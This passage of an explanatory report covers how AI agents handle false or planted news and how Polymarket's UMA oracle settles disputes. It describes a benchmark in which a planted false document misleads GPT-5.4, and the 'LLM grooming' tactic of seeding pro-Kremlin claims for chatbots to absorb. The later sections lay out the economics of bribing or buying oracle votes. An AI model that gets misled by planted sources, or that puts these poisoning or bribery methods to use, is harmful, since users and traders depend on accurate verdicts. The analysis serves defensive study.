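With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67%, even if the agent would reason perfectly with all the records. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

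Specific instructions helped more than general ones. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 100 tasks in one run. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised that to 28, and two sets of instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those two sets knowing what kind of trap the model faced, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. When they gave the model all the records at once, it solved 91 tasks despite the false document. Its main weakness was therefore gathering the records, though in some cases it found the evidence against the false answer and still gave that answer.

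The false document could mislead GPT-5.4 even when it did not look authoritative. Among tasks the model had solved without the document, it switched to the false answer 54% of the time when the document was an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% for a trade review and 83% for an audit report.

The *DRNOISE* results exaggerate the danger for ordinary news, where true reports usually state the facts directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks. Neither experiment measures how often agents encounter false pages on the real web, and newer models have since been released.

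### Rejecting true news

An agent can also be too suspicious. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model labeled a video of a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". But news often covers improbable events. The capture of a president was very unlikely on any given day, but the White House would have been far less likely to confirm it if it hadn't happened.

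Fake evidence for an event doesn't show that the event didn't happen. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how forged pictures circulated after the real capture, when no official images of Maduro in custody were available. An agent that found the forgeries should have discarded them and looked for other evidence.

Disbelief seems to be a smaller problem once a chatbot has searched. Suzgun and colleagues found 123 answers, about 1% of the total, in which a chatbot replaced the evidence it had retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro did this more often than the others, and about a fifth of its errors were of this kind.

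Warning a model about misinformation could make it reject more true claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested this with 240 false and 40 true claims about events outside the model's knowledge, and reports that a briefing about misinformation improved the model's judgment without this side effect. But with only 40 true claims, the test could easily have missed a small increase in wrong rejections.

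### Audits of news assistants

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of how chatbots answer questions about the news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had 22 broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, journalists reviewed 3,000 answers to questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" without knowing which assistant had produced them.

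The EBU and BBC found that 45% of AI-generated answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had a significant problem with sources. About 20% contained major accuracy errors, including outdated information and invented details, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. An answer could therefore count toward the 45% even if its facts were right.

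Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25% and averaged about 17%, if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. Four months later, Gemini models came first and third for accuracy in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. The results don't conflict, because that test used newer versions and did not score attribution. They also found no clear relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave a link in 98% of its answers but came fifth of six for accuracy.

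An agent that misattributes its sources may mistake a rumor for an official record. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using its 2025 figures in July 2026, so those figures may not reflect how current assistants perform.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network is really meant for AI systems. They call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in the hope that language models will learn them in training or find them in searches.

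In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found little evidence of grooming. It attributes most references to Pravda sites to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers sent 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

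The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece, objects that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts presented a falsehood as fact or tried to provoke one. It also claims that NewsGuard refused to share its prompts and counted answers as disinformation when they only warned that a story was unverified. Alyukov and colleagues asked about a wider range of Kremlin-linked claims, including some of NewsGuard's. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no references to Pravda sites when they asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network.

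NewsGuard's 33% figure is best understood as a result under unfavorable conditions rather than a rate for ordinary conversations. It is relevant to an agent that someone wants to deceive, because that person will choose the claim. The Harvard study is more informative about neutral questions, but its 13 prompts are too few to rule out successful seeding on other topics.

Later tests of the same stories can't settle the matter, because fact-checks may have filled a gap that existed when NewsGuard ran its test. In November 2025, the UTS author tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. By then NewsGuard's widely reported study was eight months old.

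The two explanations are also compatible. Lawfare describes both deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems and false stories that spread through gaps in coverage. Someone may plant stories and succeed only where few reliable pages cover the topic. A better test would ask neutral questions about planted stories on both well-covered and neglected topics, and repeat the questions as coverage grows. In the meantime, an agent should treat thin coverage as a warning whether or not anyone intended to fill the gap.

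### A procedure for checking a claim

The following steps would have prevented many of the errors above:

1. **Fix the date.** Give the agent today's date and tell it to search whenever an event could be later than its training data. A model's own sense of the date may be wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) points out that a model that names PyeongChang as the latest Winter Olympics host is implying a year between 2018 and 2021. The agent should also record when the event happened, which may differ from when an article appeared.
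2. **Search without assuming the answer.** Use neutral queries, including some in the language of the place where the event happened.
3. **Trace each report to its origin.** Open the page, check that it contains the claim, and follow its links and credits to whoever first had the information.
4. **Count independent origins.** Treat rewrites of one article as a single source.
5. **Look for the record itself.** For a bankruptcy, that is the court file. Check that it is authentic and that it concerns the right company.
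6. **Look for what would be visible if the claim were false.** A solvent supplier would probably still be accepting orders, and might have denied the story. Also check for evidence that should exist if the claim is true, since a missing court file counts against a bankruptcy.
7. **Match the required confidence to the cost of an error.** If the evidence falls short, the agent should wait, ask a person or take a smaller step that it can reverse.

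The best evidence for this approach is GPT-5.4's improvement in the *DRNOISE* tasks when its instructions distinguished summaries from records.

### The bankrupt supplier

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds after the evidence.

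Suppose 1% of similar suppliers go bankrupt in a given period, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The agent then finds three kinds of evidence (the numbers are invented):

- **The first article.** Such an article appears for 20% of bankrupt suppliers and 1% of solvent ones, a ratio of 20.
- **Five copies.** Once an article exists, five other sites copy it 55% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false. The ratio for all five copies together is 1.1.
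- **A court record.** The agent finds a matching case for 90% of bankrupt suppliers. It also finds one for 0.1% of solvent suppliers, because another company has a similar name. The ratio is 900.

| Evidence so far | Odds of bankruptcy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| First article | 20 to 99 | 16.8% |
| Plus five copies | 22 to 99 | 18.2% |
| Plus the court record | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

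The copies add 1.4 percentage points, and without them the final probability would still round to 99.5%. If the agent had treated the copies as independent reports, each with a ratio of 20, it would have put the odds at about 650,000 to 1 before looking at any court record. If it had then searched the court's files and found no case, the correct probability would have been about 2%.

The result depends heavily on the risk of a mistaken match. If 1% of solvent suppliers share a name with a bankrupt company, the court record's ratio falls to 90 and the final probability to 95%. Checking the address or registration number on the filing against the supplier's would reduce that risk.

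Whether 95% is enough depends on what the agent is about to do. Let F be the cost of acting if the claim is false, and M the cost of not acting if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability is above

F / (F + M).

Suppose canceling the supplier's contract by mistake would cost $900,000, and failing to cancel in a real bankruptcy would cost $100,000. The agent should cancel only if the probability of bankruptcy is above 90%. Reserving backup capacity elsewhere might waste $5,000 if the story is false but save the same $100,000 if it is true, so it makes sense above about 5%. If the agent has only the article and its copies, it should reserve the capacity and check the court records before canceling the contract.

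## Deciding by challenge and token vote

Traders can't settle a market by acting on their own reading of the evidence, as the purchasing agent could, because each side would rule in its own favor. Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA's optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. If people keep challenging, the question goes to a vote of UMA token holders. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never need a vote. That suggests a lower dispute rate than the 1.5% Kota gives, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods or platforms.

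### From proposal to payout

Polymarket and UMA describe the following procedure:

1. **Proposal.** A proposer selects an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, which is lost if voters reject the answer.
2. **Challenge.** For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. **Second proposal.** A challenge opens a new round, with a new proposal and another challenge window.
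4. **Second challenge and debate.** If someone challenges the second proposal too, people have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence and arguments on the chat service Discord.
5. **Secret vote.** Over 24 hours, each voter submits a hash of their vote combined with a secret random number. Without that number, anyone could calculate the hashes of "Yes" and "No" and see which one matched.
6. **Reveal.** Over the next 24 hours, voters publish their votes and random numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
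7. **Payout.** An answer wins if it receives at least 65% of all staked tokens, which are tokens that voters have locked up and can lose. Each winning share then pays $1.

A disputed question takes four to six days in total. If no answer reaches 65%, or voters use too few tokens, the question moves to the next voting round. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system UMA introduced in 2023, sets the minimum at 5 million tokens and allows voters to delete a question after four such delays.

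Token holders also vote on the first challenged proposal, but that vote determines only who loses a bond. OpenZeppelin, a security company that reviewed UMA's code in July 2026, explains that the market uses only the latest round. The extra round lets someone replace a careless answer without making every trader wait for a vote.

Polymarket's contracts on short-term price movements skip the whole procedure, because a program settles them directly from Chainlink's prices.

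### When a challenge pays

Since the winner of a dispute gets half of the losing bond under Polymarket's rules, a successful challenger typically gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750. If p is the probability that voters will reject the proposed answer, the challenger's expected profit is

375p − 750(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 2/3. A verdict of "too early" also counts as a win for the challenger, so p is the chance that the proposal fails for any reason.

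People who have bet on the market face a different calculation. Suppose a trader holds K shares that will pay $1 each if the challenge succeeds and nothing if the proposal stands. Challenging is then worthwhile when

p > 750 / (1,125 + K).

| Shares the challenger holds | Lowest chance of success that justifies a challenge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 375 | 50% |
| 1,125 | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% |
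| 100,000 | 0.7% |

If the next proposer repeats the same answer, the trader has to challenge twice and risk two bonds. For someone with 10,000 shares, that raises the chance of success needed to make challenging worthwhile to about 12%.

Large bets therefore give people a strong reason to check proposals, which helps catch wrong ones. They also give someone who has clearly lost a reason to challenge a correct answer and hope for a lucky vote. The bond doesn't deter that person much, and the challenge makes everyone else wait several days for their money.

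A fixed bond is also a weak deterrent against false proposals in large markets. Suppose someone buys 100,000 shares on the losing side for half a cent each, or $500 in total, and proposes that side as the answer. If q is the chance that a challenger notices and wins, the scheme is profitable on average unless

q > 99,500 / 100,750,

or about 98.8%. In a famous market, q is probably close to 100%, because thousands of people are watching. In an obscure one that closes in the middle of the night, two hours may not be enough.

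People with no bet on the outcome have to find enough wrong proposals to pay for their time. If checking a proposal costs $1 and a correct challenge earns $375, a lone checker breaks even when about one proposal in 375 is wrong. Checking pays less as proposers become more accurate. Competition also reduces the income, because UMA allows only one challenge to each proposal and slower checkers earn nothing.

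### Why voters might tell the truth

UMA's programs can't look up the right answer, so they can reward voters only for agreeing with one another. The hope is that voters who want to agree will settle on the truth.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a system of this kind in March 2014. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) illustrates it with two prisoners in separate rooms who see the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they choose the same one. Seven of the numbers look arbitrary and the other is 100000, so most people choose 100000. That makes 100000 a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), the answer people converge on when they cannot confer and each gains by matching the others.

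In SchellingCoin, users would report a fact such as the price of Ethereum's currency in dollars. They would first submit hashes of their reports and then reveal the reports themselves. The system would sort the reports and reward everyone whose report fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Buterin argued that the truth is the strongest Schelling point, because people can agree on it without talking, whereas to agree on a lie they would have to coordinate on one particular false answer. Police rely on the same principle when they question suspects separately.

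Truthcoin, another design from 2014, used voting with penalties to decide the outcomes of prediction markets. Rahman and colleagues contrast it with a Princeton proposal from the same year that relied on trusted arbiters. Polymarket also uses a vote, but only for disputes, so token holders don't have to vote on the thousands of questions that nobody contests.

UMA gives its voters three reasons to be honest:

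- **Penalties for missing the majority.** Someone who votes against the winning answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. Taking staked tokens as a penalty is called slashing.
- **A share of other people's penalties.** UMA divides the slashed tokens among the voters who chose the winning answer.
- **The value of the token.** UMA argues that if voters approved a false answer, people would lose confidence in the oracle and the attackers' own tokens would lose value.

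The penalty and reward for each vote are small. A voter with 10,000 tokens loses 10 for a wrong or missed vote. If voters holding 80% of the stake choose the winning answer, the same voter gains 2.5 tokens for voting with them. Everyone who stakes also regularly earns new tokens, whatever their voting record. UMA chose the 0.1% penalty so that someone who stakes but never votes correctly would roughly break even over a year. The penalty encourages people to vote, but a voter with $100,000 of tokens loses only $100 by siding with the minority and could win more than that from a modest bet on the question.

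Most of the protection therefore has to come from the token's value. UMA makes voters wait seven days to withdraw their tokens, so that attackers can't sell before the price falls. UMA assumes the price would fall to zero, but acknowledges in its FAQ that this is "probably not entirely true" and that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something.

### Voting for the expected verdict

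Rewarding agreement creates a problem even if nobody cheats. Let q be the probability that the majority will vote Yes, g the gain for matching the majority and l the loss for missing it. A Yes vote has an expected value of qg − (1 − q)l, and a No vote has one of (1 − q)g − ql. The difference between them is

(2q − 1)(g + l).

A voter who cares only about money should therefore vote Yes whenever q is above one half. The formula does not include what actually happened, which matters only because voters may expect one another to be guided by it.

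Rewarding voters for matching the majority makes no practical difference on a question such as who won a race, since everyone expects everyone else to name the winner. It matters when something other than the facts points voters to a different answer. Suppose a UMA voter in June 2026 was 90% sure that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May, but 95% sure that the others would follow Polymarket's note and vote No. The voter would earn more by voting No. An honest voter who found the note persuasive would also have voted No, so the lopsided result doesn't show how many people voted against their own judgment.

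UMA keeps votes secret until the reveal so that lazy voters can't copy others and dishonest ones can't coordinate. But the vote follows a public debate of a day or two, in which large token holders can announce how they intend to vote. Unlike the prisoners in Buterin's example, UMA's voters can talk to each other, and on an ambiguous question they may learn more from the debate about how the majority is likely to vote than about what happened.

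Buterin recognized part of this problem from the start. A voter with 49% of the votes could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow because they feared ending up in the minority. In theory, someone with 1% could do the same by offering followers a tiny payment. Buterin considered that absurd in practice because a small group would struggle to move everyone away from the obvious answer. He left open how large a group would need to be.

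People who bet on the result can also distort their reports without announcing anything. Those who own contracts on a price might all report it slightly too high while staying close enough to the middle of the reports to earn the reward. Buterin suggested defining the price very precisely or rounding it to two significant digits, so that honest reports would be identical and a small exaggeration would stand out.

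An outsider needs evidence from outside the vote to tell whether it was corrupted. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes two situations that produce the same record. In one, the truth is B, and 80% of voters report it honestly while 20% lie. In the other, the truth is A, but an attacker has bribed 80% of voters to report B.

### A bribe that can cost nothing

In January 2015, Andrew Miller devised a way to bribe voters without necessarily paying them. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a vote in which each person earns an amount P for matching the majority. An attacker promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

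Suppose the true answer is No, the normal reward is $10 and the attacker promises $11. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| What the majority does | You vote No | You vote Yes, without the bribe | You vote Yes, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes No | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Votes Yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The attacker promises to pay the bribe only if Yes loses. With that promise, voting Yes pays better whichever way the majority goes, so voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed. If everyone follows this reasoning, Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing.

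The attacker needs money to make the promise credible. With 1,001 voters, the attacker would owe the most, $5,500, if 500 people voted Yes and 501 voted No. A smart contract could hold that sum where voters could see it, and return it to the attacker if Yes won.

Larger penalties make the attack harder to finance. If each person who misses the majority also loses a $1,000 deposit, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010, and backing an offer of $1,011 to 500 people takes $505,500. A successful attack still costs nothing. Buterin favored a version in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, so voters who narrowly lose forfeit their whole deposit. An attacker would then need enough money to insure the deposits behind about half the vote.

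An agreement among voters to exploit the attacker by splitting their votes would collapse. If 51% voted for the truth and 49% for the lie, the truth would win and the attacker would have to pay the 49%, but each person in the 51% would earn more by switching sides.

UMA's *Known Issues* analyzes a related bribe, which the attacker pays whether or not the false answer wins. The analysis covers an earlier version of the system, in which half the votes decided the result and honest voters shared a total reward of r for each existing token. If the holders of half the tokens vote honestly, they earn 2r per token, so a bribe slightly above 2r per token is enough. The attacker has to bribe the holders of only half the tokens, so the total bribe is about equal to the total reward that UMA would have paid.

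The fall in the token's value does not prevent this, because a small voter's own vote is unlikely to decide the result. They lose the same amount from the fall whichever way they vote, so taking the bribe leaves them better off, even if all the token holders together would be much poorer.

The current penalties add little to the cost of such a bribe. Suppose voters have staked tokens worth $20 million. Someone who votes against a correct majority loses 0.1% of their stake and forgoes a share of other people's penalties, worth at most about another 0.054%. Compensating holders of 65% of the stake would therefore cost about $20,000. This assumes voters care only about money and ignore their own influence on the result.

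Real voters may behave differently. Someone who holds a tenth of all the tokens has good reason to protect their value, and in the Strategy vote a few wallets held most of the voting weight. Others may refuse a bribe because they are honest or doubt that the attacker will pay. Buterin observed that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and had survived anyway.

UMA's proposed defense is for token holders to raise the reward whenever someone offers a bribe. An attacker who expects this might not try. But changing the reward requires a separate vote, a question stays open for only 48 hours, and the attacker can raise the bribe too. A private bribe might not be discovered until after the vote.

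### Buying control of the vote

An attacker with enough money can skip the bribes and buy tokens. UMA's general rule is that corrupting the oracle must cost more than anyone could gain from it. Liu and colleagues turn this rule into a formula for the stake that a market needs. If π is the most that an attacker could gain from a false verdict and α is the share of votes needed to decide the question, the total stake must be at least

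r = π / α.

For a possible gain of $10 million and a threshold of 65%, r is $10 million / 0.65, or about $15.4 million. An attacker needs $10 million of tokens to control 65% of that, so losing them all would cancel the gain. If honest voters have staked $5.4 million, an attacker has to add about $10 million to outvote them.

The condition protects a market only if the attacker really does lose the tokens. UMA slashes the minority, so an attacker who wins the vote pays no penalty and even collects one from the honest voters. The only loss comes from a fall in the token's price. If the price falls by a fraction d before the attacker can sell, the requirement becomes

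r = π / (αd).

If the token's price fell by 30%, protecting the same $10 million would take about $51 million of stake. An attacker who had also bet on that fall would lose less, or could even profit.

Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 challenged contracts. By the original formula, with open interest as the possible gain, 24 of them needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had at the time. The voters' stake could not have covered the possible gain on those contracts even if UMA had been able to confiscate every token used in an attack, though this doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

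Open interest usually overestimates what an attacker could win, because the attacker has to buy shares on the losing side, and the price would probably rise long before they owned them all. But it can also be too low, because it leaves out bets on other platforms that settle by the same verdict. UMA calls contracts "parasitic" if they rely on its verdicts without registering, since they increase the gain from corruption but aren't included in its calculations.

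UMA once considered hiding its answers from such contracts. In its example, two people split $100 according to a price of $50, but a secret extra deposit changes the visible payments to $100 and $50, so an outsider would infer a price of $67. Hiding the answer this way might work for a private financial contract, but a prediction market has to publish its answer.

Blocking a verdict requires fewer tokens than choosing one. Because an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens, anyone who holds more than 35% can prevent a decision by voting the other way or not voting. With $15.4 million staked, that share is worth about $5.4 million. Blocking a verdict would delay the payout and might pressure the operators into stepping in, but it wouldn't turn a losing bet into a winning one.

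### Adding a review after the vote

All these attacks work because the vote defines the right answer. As a remedy, Buterin proposed in 2015 that anyone could "raise the alarm" after a vote by posting a deposit 50 times the normal reward. The system would then split into two copies, each with its own token and its own answer. Users would choose which copy to trust, and the other copy's token would presumably become worthless.

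With a normal reward of $10, the alarm requires a $500 deposit. In Buterin's calculation, someone who votes against the majority and raises the alarm gains $550 if the majority was wrong and loses $600 if it was right. If users reliably choose the honest copy, lying is no longer profitable. Simple machines that can't judge the facts could follow whichever token has the higher market price. Users would have to research every serious dispute, so Buterin meant the split to be a rarely used last resort.

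Liu and colleagues replace the users with a trusted reviewer. In their proposed system:

1. Someone challenges an answer, and the system estimates how much a false verdict could earn.
2. The system announces a reward for voting, and voters commit stake to the question.
3. The question goes ahead only if the stake is large enough. Otherwise it waits, or goes directly to the reviewer if all the voters together have too little.
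4. The vote settles the market, and traders get their money immediately.
5. The winning voters' stake stays locked for a period, which the researchers set at 48 hours in their tests. Anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer during that time.
6. If the reviewer finds that the verdict was false, the system slashes the voters who supported it and uses their stake to compensate the people they harmed.

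A voter can use the same tokens to back several questions, so the system has to avoid counting them twice. It divides each question's required stake among its voters in proportion to the stake they committed, and a voter's shares across all questions must not add up to more than they own. For example, a voter with $1 million could alone back one question that requires $600,000, but not two, because an attack on both would put only $1 million at risk instead of the required $1.2 million. The researchers prove that no group of voters can profit from corrupting any set of questions that passes these checks.

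They also asked how much voters would need to be paid for their trouble. Each question has a fixed pool of money, which voters share in proportion to their stake. Someone joins if their share covers the cost of checking the evidence. Since nobody knows the real costs, the researchers simulated three levels and ran 1,000 simulations of each contract at each level:

| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward that was enough for 99% of the admitted markets |
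|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Checking with AI assistance | About $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes | About $480 |

Liu and colleagues point out that one forfeited $750 bond would cover the highest of these figures. If the winner of the dispute still took half, the remaining $375 would cover only the first two.

The rewards are low partly because a small market needs very few voters. Suppose a false verdict could earn $130,000, so the required stake is $200,000. One person with $300,000 staked can meet that requirement, and a $4 reward pool pays for 20 minutes of their time. They have little reason to lie, since they would lose more than the lie could earn. But they can still make a mistake, and the system doesn't ensure that anyone else examines the evidence and votes to correct it.

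The proof also rests on strong assumptions. Every question must have a clear correct answer that voters learn if they make the effort to check. Someone must appeal every corrupt verdict in time, and the reviewer must always be right. The suit and Strategy contracts don't meet the first condition, and the researchers cite both as disputes over interpretation that their system doesn't cover. Someone who can't profitably bribe the voters could try to bribe the reviewer instead.

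An appeal doesn't reverse the payout, so a false verdict could remain on the public record after the reviewer rejected it. Traders would receive compensation, though perhaps in a token that had just lost value. A developer who used market verdicts as training labels would also need to collect the reviewer's findings, or the error would stay in the data.

### The managed oracle

UMA has also added people with special powers, but in a different way. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that restricts who can propose answers. Polymarket's documentation still states that anyone can do so. The code that OpenZeppelin reviewed between 21 and 27 July 2026 supports approved lists of proposers and gives UMA and Polymarket several other controls:

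| Step | Basic optimistic oracle | Managed version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing an answer | Anyone who posts a bond | Proposers on an approved list |
| Setting the bond and challenge window | Part of each request | Managers can change them for individual questions |
| Challenging an answer | Anyone who posts a bond | Anyone who posts a bond |
| Deciding a dispute | Token vote | Token vote |
| Making the answer final | Follows from an unchallenged proposal or a vote | An approved operator, called a resolver, has to act |
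| Settling a market that gets stuck | Further voting rounds | A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter a result |

Some of these controls address weaknesses in the original design. Experienced proposers will probably make fewer premature proposals, which cause most of the disputes that reach a vote. A manager can raise the bond on a market with $100 million at stake, where $750 is trivial, or extend the window for a question that needs local knowledge. An administrator who can enter a result could also stop someone who had bought enough tokens to win a vote, but only before the payout.

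But the controls create new ways for a verdict to fail. An answer that nobody challenges no longer becomes final when the window closes and must wait for the resolver. OpenZeppelin notes that the program sets no limit on how long a question can stay open. The resolver also has to release the bonds from an earlier disputed round, so a challenger who was right depends on the same operator to get paid. UMA replied that it chose this arrangement deliberately and that its records contain what the resolver needs to find those bonds.

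OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity flaws, which is reassuring about programming mistakes. But it treated everyone with special permissions as fully trusted and excluded problems that only a dishonest operator could cause, so its review doesn't show that traders are safe from the operators. An upgrade administrator can replace the oracle's entire program, and UMA's voting system also allows emergency proposals that bypass the normal vote.

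Rahman and colleagues call a prediction market decentralized if at least one of its main operations is open to everyone. Polymarket qualifies because outsiders can challenge answers and buy tokens to vote on them. But a market can meet this definition even if a company controls the verdict. Under the managed system, a question needs an approved proposer to start the process and an approved operator to finish it, and an administrator can enter a result another way.

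The vote is still a useful check because it is public, so operators would have to overrule it openly. But traders now rely on the honesty of UMA's and Polymarket's staff as well as on the incentives of token holders. If a verdict is wrong, the companies will also find it harder to argue that only the voters are responsible.

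## How token votes have worked in contested cases

UMA's votes become public once voters reveal them, so outsiders can compare people's votes with their bets. Journalists at Barron's, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg analyzed these records in May 2026 and found that a few wallets hold much of the voting power and that voters often have bet on the questions they decide. None of them measured how often the verdicts were wrong.

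### Voters with bets on the outcome

Token holders can vote on questions they have bet on, according to the Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). The Journal used blockchain data to link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that over the past year at least one voter had a financial stake in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five.

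The true share is probably higher, because a voter who bets from a separate wallet may leave no visible link. But the figure also counts disputes in which the only voter with a financial interest had a few dollars at stake and a tiny share of the vote.

Barron's found conflicts far more often. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) took a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had decided over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the question. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 83%, so chance alone can't explain the gap between 72% and one in five. The two newsrooms covered different periods and probably matched wallets differently.

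In all 36 cases, the voters voted for the outcome they had bet on. This alone doesn't show bad faith, since someone who bets on Yes because the evidence favors it will also vote Yes honestly. Devor found nobody who voted against their own bet, which is more suspicious because some bettors should have turned out to be wrong. But a trader who loses confidence in a bet can sell it before voting, and would then not be counted as a voter with a stake.

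Hart Lambur of UMA told Barron's that the interested votes were "meaningless to the final resolution". Anyone with the voting records can test this by removing the interested voters and checking whether the winning answer would still have passed. Let Y be the winning answer's share of all staked tokens and c the share held by interested voters on the winning side. Without them, the answer still reaches UMA's 65% threshold if

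(Y − c) / (1 − c) ≥ 0.65, or c ≤ (Y − 0.65) / 0.35.

If an answer won with 87% of the stake, removing the interested voters on its side would change the result only if they held more than about 63% of all staked tokens. Lambur may therefore be right about most lopsided votes. But the calculation leaves out any votes that interested people persuaded others to cast.

### A few large wallets

Bloomberg analyzed three years of voting. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of the UMA votes used to settle Polymarket contracts. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* says that more than 6,400 addresses had taken part.

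Other counts also show that a few wallets hold much of the voting power. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets controlled more than half the votes in most disputes. In October 2025, Rahman and colleagues put the share of the top five wallets at 45.6% and that of the top 13 at over 65%, enough for those 13 to pass an answer on their own. The number of people behind these wallets is uncertain, because one person can own several wallets and one wallet can represent many people. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* describes UMA.rocks, a startup that pools its customers' tokens and lets a committee vote with them. UMA.rocks accounted for around 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

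Bloomberg's figures don't support BitcoinWorld's further claim that the nine wallets determined the outcome of every contract that went to dispute resolution in April 2026. Holders of half the stake can block an answer, but they can't reach 65% without other voters.

The nine wallets were on the winning side of nearly every dispute, which is weak evidence of control. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* found that in 26 of 30 disputes in 2025, at least 95% of the vote went to the winning answer. Almost every large wallet is on the winning side of a vote like that, whether it leads the others or follows them.

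### Why the dispute rates differ

Polymarket answers criticism of UMA by pointing out that disputes are rare. The published rates range from 0.21% to 1.5% because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's statement to Devor | Contracts that reached a token vote in the 12 months to May 2026 | 0.21% |
| Wen and colleagues | Contracts that someone challenged at least once, up to October 2025 (558 of 140,582) | 0.40% |
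| Kota | Challenged proposals among all those made to UMA, including ones from other platforms | About 1.5% |

A challenge often ends without a deciding vote because nobody challenges the second proposal. Polymarket's figure excludes these cases, so it should be the lowest.

Routine contracts also make the rate look smaller. Back-to-back five-minute Bitcoin contracts add up to 288 a day, or about 105,000 a year. The two-month study of them by Dai and colleagues covered about 16,000, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). A program settles these contracts from a price feed, so they can't lead to a token vote, but they presumably still count as markets in Polymarket's total.

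ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) shows that the number of new crypto markets grew about a hundredfold in 2025, while the number of new political markets grew about 2.3-fold. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) covers 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026. With so many routine contracts, the overall dispute rate could fall even if disputes over political questions became more common.

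Disputed contracts account for a much larger share of the money traded. Outlook Money reports that 230 contracts with over $1 billion in trading went through UMA's process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. ReadOn puts Polymarket's total trading in the first quarter at $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month. Trading in the contracts disputed in April was therefore equal to more than a tenth of a normal month's total. This comparison is rough, because that trading may have taken place over several months.

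Bloomberg also found that contracts with higher trading volume are disputed more often, according to Coinlive. More people read a large contract's rules, and more stand to gain from a challenge. Doubt about the outcome can also increase trading, because people keep buying and selling while they disagree about who has won. The contract on a permanent peace with Iran, for example, kept trading during its dispute. A trader in a large contract about a war therefore faces a much higher risk of a dispute than 0.21%.

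### The Ukraine mineral deal

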